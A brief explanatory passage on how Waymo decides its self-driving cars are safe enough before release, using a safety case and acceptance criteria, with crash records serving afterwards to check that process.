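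Waymo says it decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, using a safety case and acceptance criteria. It uses the road record afterwards to check whether that process worked, and doesn't treat the crash comparison as proof that the cars are safe enough. A company entering a snowy city for the first time has no crash record there, so it has to work out in advance how its cars could fail.
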